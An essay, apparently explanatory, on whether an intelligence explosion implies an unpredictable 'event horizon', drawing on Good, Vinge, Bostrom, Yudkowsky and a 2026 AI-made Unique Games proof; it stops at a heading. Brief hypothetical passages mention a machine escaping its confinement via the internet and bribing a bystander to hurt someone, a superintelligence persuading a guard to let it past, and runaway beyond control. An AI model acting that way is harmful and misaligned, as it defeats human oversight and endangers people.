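# Does an intelligence explosion imply an unpredictable future? How the event horizon claim and the intelligence explosion claim are related

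## What are the event horizon claim and the intelligence explosion claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology produces minds smarter than any human, with drastic consequences. Writers use the term for at least two different claims. The event horizon claim is that people can no longer foresee what will happen after smarter-than-human minds arrive. The intelligence explosion claim is that a machine good at designing machines can design a better one, which can do the same again, and so on until machine ability far exceeds ours.

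People often confuse the event horizon claim with the intelligence explosion claim. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes two recent examples from men who run AI companies. Elon Musk said in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that June, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Klainerman, a mathematician, takes the event horizon here to mean a point of no return, when somebody has built a system that can improve itself without help. On that reading, both remarks are intelligence explosion claims, and neither is about whether the future can be predicted.

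### Good's argument

The intelligence explosion claim is the older one. I. J. Good, a British mathematician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, published it in 1965 in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats that paper as the origin of the singularity idea.

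Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

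Good's premises don't justify the word "unquestionably." They support the conclusion that there would be one better machine, and perhaps one more after that. An explosion requires the improvements to continue without getting smaller. If each improvement is harder to make than the last, the gains can shrink until they are negligible, even though each machine designs a better one.

In this passage, Good predicts that after the intelligence explosion, human intelligence will be far behind and human invention will no longer be needed. He does not suggest that the future becomes unknowable.

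### Vinge's runaway and Vinge's wall

The event horizon claim comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He then wrote a short piece for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces both the interview and the key passage from *Omni*. In that passage, Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach "a kind of singularity", which he likens to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he complains that science fiction writers can no longer extrapolate realistically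 to an interstellar future, and that anyone who wants to set a story more than a century ahead has to put a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

There is no self-improving machine in the passage. Good had an explosion without a horizon, and here is a horizon without an explosion.

Vinge combined the two claims in his fiction a little later. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, characters in the stories of *Across Realtime* return from some years of isolation to find humanity gone. They work out that innovations that used to take years were taking months and then days before the record ends.

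*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that made the idea famous, also makes both claims. It lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, human-computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge writes that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

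The essay supports its growth claim with an analogy to evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests everything in the real world. Humans can run "what-if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would outpace humans by a comparable margin. They would also work on making still more intelligent entities, so each advance would come sooner than the last. The essay describes the result as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

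Vinge states the knowledge half of the claim almost immediately afterward. He calls the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded" and says that science fiction writers, who encounter it first, feel "an opaque wall across the future". He says he has only analogies for what happens a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

Vinge doesn't really say why an intellectual runaway would make the future unpredictable. He puts the two ideas side by side and connects them with the thought that the new regime will differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. The essay also describes "the essence of the Singularity" in two different ways, as "the superhumanity" in one place and "the intellectual runaway" in another. Vinge gave a clearer reason in the 2001 interview, when he said that the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so the results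 would be "in some sense unknowable". That reason doesn't depend on speed, so it would apply just as well to superhuman minds that worked slowly.

Vinge also quotes an older remark with the same double character. In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought this was close to his own idea but not quite the same, because von Neumann appeared to be thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intellect.

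### The black hole

The terms "singularity" and "event horizon" both come from the physics of black holes. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, puts a singularity at the center of a black hole, where the equations give infinite values. Physicists generally take this to mean that the theory breaks down there. The event horizon is a boundary farther out from which no signal can return. For a non-rotating black hole of mass *M*, its radius is 2*GM*/*c*², where *G* is the gravitational constant and *c* is the speed of light. This is about three kilometers for the mass of the Sun. Relativity still works at the horizon, so a physicist can calculate what happens to an astronaut who falls through it, even though nobody outside will ever see it happen.

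Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point where a theory fails, rather than a horizon beyond which no information reaches us. In replies to his critics in 1998, he explained that he took the word from relativity (which presumably took it from mathematics) to mean a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He repeated the explanation in the slides of Vinge (2005), *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, adding that what lies beyond is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Both times he denied that anything has to become infinite.

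The phrase "event horizon" seems to come from people other than Vinge. It does not appear in his 1993 essay, and the *Omni* passage refers to the center of the black hole, not its edge. The earliest clear use is by Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, who introduced Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) to the readers of *Whole Earth Review* that winter. Brand wondered whether we were approaching a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognizable. He put the words in quotation marks, so they may already have been in use. He used them again in *The Singularity* (1999), a chapter about people whom technology carries "over the event horizon into invisibility" while others lag behind.

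Taken literally, the event horizon is the worse metaphor of the two. No one receives signals from the future, with or without superhuman minds in it, so in that sense all of the future is behind a horizon. Forecasters rely on a model, and the worry is that their model will fail. Even a black hole's horizon does not hide everything, since an outside observer can still measure the hole's mass, spin and charge. A horizon also prevents whatever crosses it from coming back. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) uses the horizon in one explanation both as a limit on what we can foresee and as "a point of no return". Klainerman reads Musk's and Altman's remarks as using only the second meaning.

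### Pulling the claims apart

People who discussed Vinge's idea in the 1990s noticed early that it was more than one idea. Much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Hal Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, observed that some members took the singularity to be a literally infinite rate of progress, while others saw "more of an event horizon", a point after which things are so different that people from before cannot comprehend them. Finney remarked that we are already in the middle of a singularity by the second standard, since someone from a few thousand years ago would find most of what we do incomprehensible.

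In *Re: Black Goo*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) replied to a correspondent who had defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom said this definition makes the singularity relative to the observer. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, there would be no singularity for him, even if computing power were exploding. He suggested keeping "singularity" for the explosive growth and calling the point past which prediction becomes meaningless "the horizon".

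In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment; 13 did, Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed. In his comment, Bostrom split the singularity into three claims: Verticality (extremely fast technological development), Superintelligence (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence), and Unpredictability (a limit past which we can know next to nothing about what is coming). He wrote that Vinge seemed to believe all three, but asked whether they were all part of the definition. If Verticality and Superintelligence came true and Unpredictability did not, would the singularity have failed to happen, or would it have happened and Vinge been mistaken about its nature? Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. It is, but asking it requires recognizing that some of the claims could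 be true while another is false.

In his answer, Vinge reduced his position to two points: that the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point includes an intelligence explosion. Verticality, he said, was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, whereas five years earlier, in 1993, he had treated "intellectual runaway" as the essence of the singularity. He still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer, but he no longer made speed part of the definition.

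Vinge also weakened his claim about unknowability. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), he had said he chose the word "singularity" because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". In 1998 he called it "very credible" that a superhuman world would be less knowable than the past. He admitted that his intuition still favored the stronger claim of complete unknowability, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view of superhumans plausible.

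In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussion of the singularity into three "logically distinct" schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. Later writers mostly use this division.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up; the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
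| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far weirder than most science fiction. | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds smarter than the smartest humans can use that intelligence to become smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

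Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Oddly, in his table the core claim of the Event Horizon school is about weirdness, and only its strong claim is about prediction. Weirdness and unpredictability are different properties. A very strange world can be quite easy to forecast, at least in outline, and an ordinary stock market is very hard to forecast even though it is familiar.

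In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature: accelerating change; self-improving technology; the intelligence explosion; the emergence of superintelligence; the prediction horizon; a phase transition to new forms of organization; a "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings larger payoffs but also instability, until there is a crisis; an inflexion point, where growth starts to slow down; and infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people believe in. He reduces these to three main groups that match Yudkowsky's schools, and comments that writers often conflate things that would probably, but not necessarily, occur together.

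In his wording of the prediction horizon, the future becomes impossible to predict because of "rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence". These are two separate arguments. One is that we cannot forecast what minds better than our own will do. The other is that we cannot forecast a world that changes too fast, whoever is changing it. An intelligence explosion would bring about both conditions, which is probably one reason people find it so natural to move from the intelligence explosion claim to the event horizon claim.

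Later authors differ on whether to separate the meanings of "singularity". *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* lists the limit on prediction and the intelligence explosion as separate meanings and discusses only the explosion. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* defines the singularity as a combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, and uses the event horizon to explain the discontinuity.

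### Weak and strong forms

Each claim has a cautious version and a bold one, and much of the disagreement about whether one claim implies the other comes from people having different versions in mind.

- Weak horizon claim: once smarter-than-human minds exist, the future is markedly less predictable to humans than it was before.
- Strong horizon claim: once smarter-than-human minds exist, humans can predict nothing useful about what follows.
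- Weak explosion claim: AI that helps to improve AI creates a feedback loop that speeds up progress.
- Strong explosion claim: the loop sustains itself. Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until capability is far above human level.

The loop in the explosion claims is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. In the strong explosion claim, this loop leads to a superintelligence, a mind or system of minds far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

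The weak and strong explosion claims differ in how much feedback they require. Suppose that each improvement triggers on average *k* further improvements of similar size. One initial improvement then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5 and 10 if *k* is 0.9, and in both cases the process dies out. The sum has no limit once *k* reaches 1, and above 1 each round is bigger than the one before. At 0.9, the weak claim is easily true, because feedback has multiplied the original gain tenfold, but the strong claim is false. A period with *k* above 1 doesn't do much to support the strong claim if *k* then drops, because that claim requires the chain to continue until capability is far above ours.

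That definition doesn't specify how long a round takes. A loop with *k* at 1.2 and ten years per round would be slow, but it would still count as an explosion. Speed is an extra assumption, which Yudkowsky makes when he supposes that progress would run on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons.

Few people dispute the weak explosion claim. Finney pointed out in 1996 that engineers already used fast computers to build faster ones. Klainerman, a skeptic, grants that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve proposes and evaluates changes to algorithms used in training its own underlying language model. But he considers improving components under human direction "radically different" from a process that sustains itself. In the terms above, he accepts that *k* is more than zero but sees no sign that it is more than one.

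The horizon claims are harder to pin down, because "unpredictable" is an unfinished word. It leaves open at least four things.

Bostrom's point about the observer applies here, because how predictable the future is depends on who is predicting it. A superintelligence might predict the behavior of its peers rather well. Humans who lived among superintelligences and could ask them questions might do better than humans guessing from decades earlier. In Brand's picture, people near the leading edge of technology would still follow what was happening after everyone else had lost track. The claims as worded are about humans, but a human with an honest machine adviser is in a very different position from one without.

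LessWrong, a discussion site for these topics, describes the event horizon thesis but adds that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even if we have no idea how. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the event horizon claim is true of the same case, if one cares about the outcome and the other about the method.

The level of detail matters as much. Vinge's evidence comes from novelists, who need a lot of detail, such as what people eat for breakfast in 2150. An insurer or a finance ministry can get by with a range of outcomes and rough odds, so they may still be able to make useful predictions when a novelist can't. The strong horizon claim requires that nobody can, since it rules out any useful prediction.

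Finally, the sources differ in how far ahead the forecasts look. The *Omni* piece is concerned with stories set more than a century ahead, and the 1993 essay with the day or two after the event. Forecasts a century ahead were bad long before computers, so bad forecasts across the singularity don't show that the singularity makes forecasting harder. The weak horizon claim is comparative, and a fair comparison uses forecasts over the same length of time. For the claim to hold, ten-year forecasts made after smarter minds arrive would have to be clearly worse than ten-year forecasts made before, on the same sort of question.

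Another difference is that the horizon claims cover smarter-than-human minds of any origin, while the explosion claims are about AI. Three of Vinge's four routes to such minds are not simply a matter of building an AI. Engineering a human genius, for example, could test the horizon claim without any machine improving another.

### What it would mean for one claim to imply the other

"Implies" has at least three senses in this debate.

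The strictest relation is logical entailment. One claim entails another if there is no possible situation in which the first is true and the second false. A single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is therefore enough to show that the first does not entail the second.

The two claims might also be related more loosely, with the explosion claim entailing the horizon claim only when combined with a bridging premise, an extra assumption that connects them. One such premise is "humans cannot forecast minds far more capable than their own". Arguments of this kind can be good. But any claim entails any other if the right premise is added (here, "if there is an explosion, there is a horizon" would be enough), so the argument is good only if there are independent reasons to believe the premise.

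The loosest relation is evidence, where one claim merely makes the other more probable. Unlike the other relations, evidence always runs both ways. If learning of an explosion raises the probability of a horizon, then learning of a horizon raises the probability of an explosion. Both statements mean that the two occur together more often than they would by chance, or in symbols, that P(*A* and *B*) is greater than P(*A*) × P(*B*). The two increases in probability can differ a good deal in size.

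Two forms of each claim and two directions give eight possible entailments, but not all of them need checking. The strong explosion claim entails the weak one, since a loop that sustains itself speeds things up. The strong horizon claim also entails the weak one, provided people could predict something useful beforehand. So if the strong explosion claim doesn't entail the weak horizon claim, no version of the explosion claim entails any version of the horizon claim. The same reasoning applies in the other direction if the strong horizon claim doesn't entail the weak explosion claim.

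According to the strong explosion claim, capability ends up far above human level. The horizon claims apply "once smarter-than-human minds exist", so an explosion would satisfy their condition. Their conclusion about prediction would still need its own argument.

If smarter-than-human minds do arrive, there are four possible combinations.

| | Humans can no longer foresee what follows | Humans can still foresee what follows |
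|---|---|---|
| Improvement sustains itself | Both claims hold, as in Vinge's 1993 essay: the runaway and the wall. | Explosion alone. This is Bostrom's case of Verticality and Superintelligence without Unpredictability. |
| Improvement does not sustain itself | Horizon alone. Smarter minds arrive slowly, perhaps stop improving, and baffle people anyway. | Neither holds. Smarter minds arrive slowly and people keep track of what they are doing. |

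The bottom row is not empty by definition. Sandberg describes a simple model in which machine intelligence grows in a straight line, with no acceleration at all, and at some point passes a human level that stays constant. (The future that Vinge described in case the singularity does not happen, where hardware levels off and nothing ever "wakes up", falls outside the table, because there the smarter minds never come.)

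A coherent story in the top right cell shows that the explosion claim doesn't entail the horizon claim, and one in the bottom left cell shows that the horizon claim doesn't entail the explosion claim. But the cell a story belongs in can depend on whether the horizon claim is strong or weak. For example, a self-sustaining explosion might produce a superintelligence whose goal everyone knows but whose methods no one can follow. Humans can predict something useful about that future, so the strong horizon claim is false and the story has an explosion without a horizon. The weak horizon claim may well be true of the same future if people could follow the methods of whoever was in charge before, and the story then moves one cell to the left.

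## Does the existence of smarter minds make the future unpredictable?

Vinge's clearest reason for expecting a horizon was that the creative impetus would no longer come from us. This implies an unpredictable future only if a mind can't predict a better mind. Most arguments for that claim begin with chess.

### The Deep Blue argument

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The argument about it has three steps:

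1. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue could play as well as Deep Blue, simply by making the moves they predicted.
2. No human can play that well.
3. So no human can predict every move of Deep Blue.

(Step 2 was only just true in 1997, when Kasparov lost the match by a single point. No human now comes close to the best programs.)

*Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI theory website Arbital, generalizes the argument. The principle is that a less capable mind cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one in a complex domain, meaning one too complicated for perfect play. It does not hold for tic-tac-toe, because anyone who knows the basic strategies already plays perfectly, and even the smartest machine could not find a better move.

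Step 3 rules out only perfect prediction of Deep Blue's moves, so the argument is compatible with rather good prediction. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of guessing each move, since many are obvious recaptures or the only way out of check. In a game of 40 moves, the player would miss four on average and would get all 40 right about 1.5% of the time. This player could still lose every game if the missed moves are the ones that decide it.

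A commenter on the Arbital page objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program on paper. That's right in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than 1,100 years to work through three minutes of its computing. Vinge's principle therefore applies to minds with limited time and no machine to help them. A person with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict every move of the first, but could also play as well as it does, so step 1 still holds.

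In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof by contradiction of the general version. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

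The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It assumes that the person predicts unaided. If a superintelligence published its plans and kept to them, anybody could predict its decisions, and even copy them, without getting any smarter. The proof also has to cover all decisions in all domains, since being able to predict how a superintelligence will play tic-tac-toe doesn't make a person its equal. It therefore shows only that anyone working unaided will get some of a superintelligence's decisions wrong.

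Yampolskiy's definition is nearly as modest. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if we know its final goals. He says this doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, and notes that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would play to win, which it did. So the proof is about exact actions and doesn't show that results are unpredictable.

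Yampolskiy cites some other limits on prediction that have less to do with intelligence. Rice's theorem shows that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will exhibit some given non-trivial behavior. The theorem applies to unintelligent programs as much as to intelligent ones, and it doesn't stop anyone from predicting what a particular program will do. But he also reports Israeli and Goldenfeld's finding that some physical processes are predictable at a coarser level of description, even though nobody can work out their details except by running them step by step.

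All this gives the weak horizon claim some support, but less than it may seem, because the claim compares the future with the past, and most people could never predict Kasparov's moves either. Other grandmasters, however, could often follow his play and explain it to everyone else. Once a mind is better than every human, people will have no human expert to ask.

### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

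Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a capable agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will reach. Yudkowsky explains the idea in *Belief in Intelligence* with a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't help him predict the moves, but he can still infer from it that Kasparov will probably win.

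His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the car will turn left or right at any intersection, but he can predict that it will arrive at the airport. To predict this, he doesn't need to know where the trip starts, only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system rates players by their results, and if one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

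*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Between equals, *E* is 0.5, and nobody can say who will come out ahead. A player rated 400 points higher expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91 of the points. At 800 points the figure is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

As the gap in ability grows, the result gets easier to predict, but the weaker player gets worse at guessing the stronger player's moves. The Elo formula doesn't measure this decline, but the Deep Blue argument shows roughly why it happens. A player who could guess all of an opponent's moves could play to the same standard and expect a score of 0.5. One who expects only 0.09 must be missing moves that matter, and one who expects 0.01 must be missing more of these moves, or more important ones.

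This kind of uncertainty is different from randomness. In a thought experiment by Yudkowsky, a spectator assigns a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make in each position. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. Another machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator is equally unsure about either machine's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win its games and RandomBlue to lose them. A strange move from Deep Blue suggests that its search has found something good, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So someone who can't predict the individual moves may still be able to predict the outcome.

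The prediction depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose a player is rated 800 points above the opposition, but we think there is an even chance that the player has taken a bribe to lose. Such a player can lose about as reliably as win, so the expected score is (0.99 + 0.01)/2, or 0.5. Greater ability wouldn't make the result easier to predict unless we knew which result the player wanted. Whether people could know a superintelligence's goal is a separate problem.

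### When we don't know all the rules

Chess is also unusual in that its rules are complete and everyone knows them. A spectator who cannot predict any of the moves still knows which moves are legal and which positions count as wins.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

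Superior intelligence is only one way an agent can become uncontainable. Yudkowsky points out that a program could be less competent than a human overall and still surprise us, because it searches options that people rarely consider. He thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies we wouldn't recognize in advance as successful. Yudkowsky's example is a sketch of an air conditioner shown to someone in the eleventh century. That person would understand a plan to cool the house by running river water over its surfaces. But without knowing the physics behind the air conditioner, they would have no reason to think the sketch was a good idea.

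If our eleventh-century householder learns that a visitor from the future wants to cool the house and knows how, they can still predict that the house will become cool. But they can't foresee the side effects, such as the damage that early refrigerants did to the ozone layer. They also can't tell which goals are achievable. An eleventh-century scholar asked whether people would one day fly to the Moon or turn lead into gold with chemicals might well have picked the wrong one. In chess, we know that winning is possible. Where we don't know the rules, knowing an agent's ability and goal isn't enough to predict success, because the goal may be impossible for any mind.

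This kind of situation can arise even in a simple game. Normally we can predict that a perfect tic-tac-toe player will only draw against a competent human. But Yudkowsky imagines a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face. The prediction of a draw might then fail, even though the forecaster made no mistake about tic-tac-toe.

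People disagree about how much of the real world is like this, and Yampolskiy quotes arguments on both sides. One is that we know some domains very well. We have measured the rules of chemistry precisely and know where they come from, so we can be confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent won't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who took part in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, similarly argued that we can at least use the laws of physics to exclude some futures. The opposing argument is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain, so there is no obvious reason to think ours is the first generation to know the real laws of the universe.

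The historical argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. It is weaker for physics, because we have tested our theories to many decimal places and tenth-century scholars had not. It is stronger for human psychology, where nobody has a comparable theory and people keep discovering new ways to influence each other. It is therefore much safer to predict that a superintelligence will not travel faster than light than to predict that it will not persuade a guard to let it past.

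### The Unique Games proof

A recent case from mathematics has a capable agent, a known goal and complete rules. Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the constraints from puzzles where every attempt violates nearly all of them. (A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that most experts think have none.) If the conjecture is true, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard for many practical optimization problems.

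On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results that included a Unique Games proof. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an internal model produced them. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems. The Unique Games proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Specialists did not foresee the construction. Proofs in this field typically encode the value of each unknown as a long string, so that a test can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", unlike either the "long code" or the "short code" that researchers knew. She still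 thought that another code, which she considered natural, might also lead to a proof.

Xie, who used an AI system to read each selected proof and search for precedents, also found none for the central device, a "latent alphabet gadget". The gadget adds noise that rarely changes the result of an honest decoding but that a large class of simple substitutes for the decoder would detect. An existing theorem then applies unchanged, so the unforeseen part fits into a framework that human mathematicians had built.

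The surprise at the construction is weak evidence for Vinge's principle, which is about superior minds in particular. Specialists regularly fail to foresee their human colleagues' proofs too, since anyone who could predict a proof line by line would already have the proof.

The difficulty of reading the proof afterward is somewhat better evidence. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently so far understood almost none of the new proofs. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She got usable statements of what the gadget does from an AI model called Astra, which assembled them from claims throughout the paper. But she attributed much of the difficulty to horrible writing, which is little evidence of superhuman intelligence.

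The result was also hard to predict. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that some researchers had expected someone to refute the conjecture eventually. Boaz Barak of Harvard, once one of its most vocal doubters, called a series of papers from that time "very strong evidence" that it was true. Aaronson recalls that Moshkovitz never doubted the conjecture, while many of her colleagues did. The timing surprised people too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, got a text message on September 11 asking whether he was close to settling the problem, and at first thought it was a joke. Then more messages arrived with rumors about OpenAI.

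Vingean uncertainty allows a narrower prediction. Someone who knew the model was good enough could have predicted that it would produce a valid proof or a valid disproof, but not which one or how it would work. That prediction requires knowing how capable the agent is. Elo ratings provide this information for chess players, but few people outside OpenAI had it for the model.

Once the proof existed, a computer could check it whether or not anyone understood it. Lean can verify a proof because the rules of logic are complete and precise, but no such program can verify that a new drug is safe or that an economic policy will work. In those domains, people would have to wait for the results or trust the mind that made the proposal.

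### Goldfish and insects

Vinge's other argument for a horizon is that superhuman minds would be as far above us as we are above goldfish, so we would understand them as little as goldfish understand us. A goldfish doesn't know that chess exists, let alone which move a player will make. If the analogy holds, we couldn't predict what superhuman minds would do or what would result, because we couldn't grasp what they were trying to achieve.

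Robin Hanson replied in the 1998 discussion that understanding depends on whether a mind can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general, not on where it ranks in intelligence. Theories of language and computation sharply distinguish general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, from much more restricted ones. Humans are general systems, unlike goldfish. Hanson added that some really stupid computer programs can take in almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. He accepted that the best account of new minds might use concepts that nobody has developed yet, but saw little reason to think that we couldn't develop those concepts ourselves or have them explained to us.

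Hanson's reply seems right about what goldfish lack, but it depends heavily on the word "eventually". A person with pencil and paper is a general system too, and would eventually work out Deep Blue's next move, but it would take a thousand years or so. A forecaster has to understand something before it happens, so being able to understand it in principle is not much use. The reply also works best when somebody is willing to explain. In Hanson's favor, Moshkovitz could describe the odd code in the Unique Games proof within a day of its release, but she had the proof in front of her and a machine that answered questions about it.

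Hal Finney's reply, also from 1998, used insects instead. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so it means little that they don't understand us. To make the analogy precise, we have to ask whether the simple model of the world embodied in their behavior works for humans at the level of detail it deals with. Finney thought it worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and this is a successful prediction because some people try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have done very well around humans without knowing what a human is. Similarly, we might predict the things about posthumans that matter to us without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

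This reply is based only on the insects' successes. Butterflies fly away from a net, but their model of the world doesn't include insecticide or a farmer plowing up a meadow, which matter to them at least as much. The species we see around us are also the ones whose habits happened to suit life with humans. Finney's insects are a good counterexample to the strong horizon claim, since they show that a very simple mind can have useful expectations about a far better one. But they give us less reason to think those expectations would cover the biggest dangers.

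Bostrom separated understanding a mind's experience from predicting its behavior, which the goldfish analogy conflates. We might never know what it is like to be a posthuman, and in that sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he argued that ordinary humans could still usefully predict much of what posthumans do. Similarly, a farmer doesn't know what the world smells like to a dog, but knows quite well what the dog will do when a stranger comes to the gate.

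In his reply to these critics, Vinge noted that they most often objected to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas he was used to people doubting that anyone could build a machine equal to a human. He conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He gave some reasons for his contrary intuition, but admitted that several depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like.

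He even described a superhuman that people might find easy to imagine. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the same might be true of a better mind. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, with an enormous amount of unconscious processing giving it extraordinarily good intuition. We could then understand it about as well as we understand a brilliant friend. Vinge's principle would still apply, because we couldn't predict its hunches, and perhaps it couldn't either.

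Vinge also said that he liked to speculate about superhumans, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow. That is hard to reconcile with the strong horizon claim, because if humans can predict nothing useful about superhumans, speculating about them can't save anyone.

Neither the Deep Blue argument nor the goldfish analogy assumes self-improvement. IBM's engineers built Deep Blue, which never designed a successor. Evolution, rather than self-improvement, produced the gap between goldfish and people over hundreds of millions of years. Both arguments start from a mind better than ours, and they would apply equally to one that took a thousand years to build and then never improved again. An intelligence explosion would produce a mind better than ours, so Vinge's principle can serve as a bridging premise from the strong explosion claim to a horizon. But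 the principle implies a horizon only for predicting exact actions, and superior minds from any other source would create the same horizon.

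## Does faster progress make the future harder to predict?

Sandberg listed rapid change as a separate reason for a prediction horizon. It has to be assessed on its own because progress could speed up without anyone getting smarter. For example, millions of engineers no smarter than today's could run as software on fast computers. Vinge's principle would not apply to them, but they might still change the world too quickly for anyone to forecast it.

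### A growth equation

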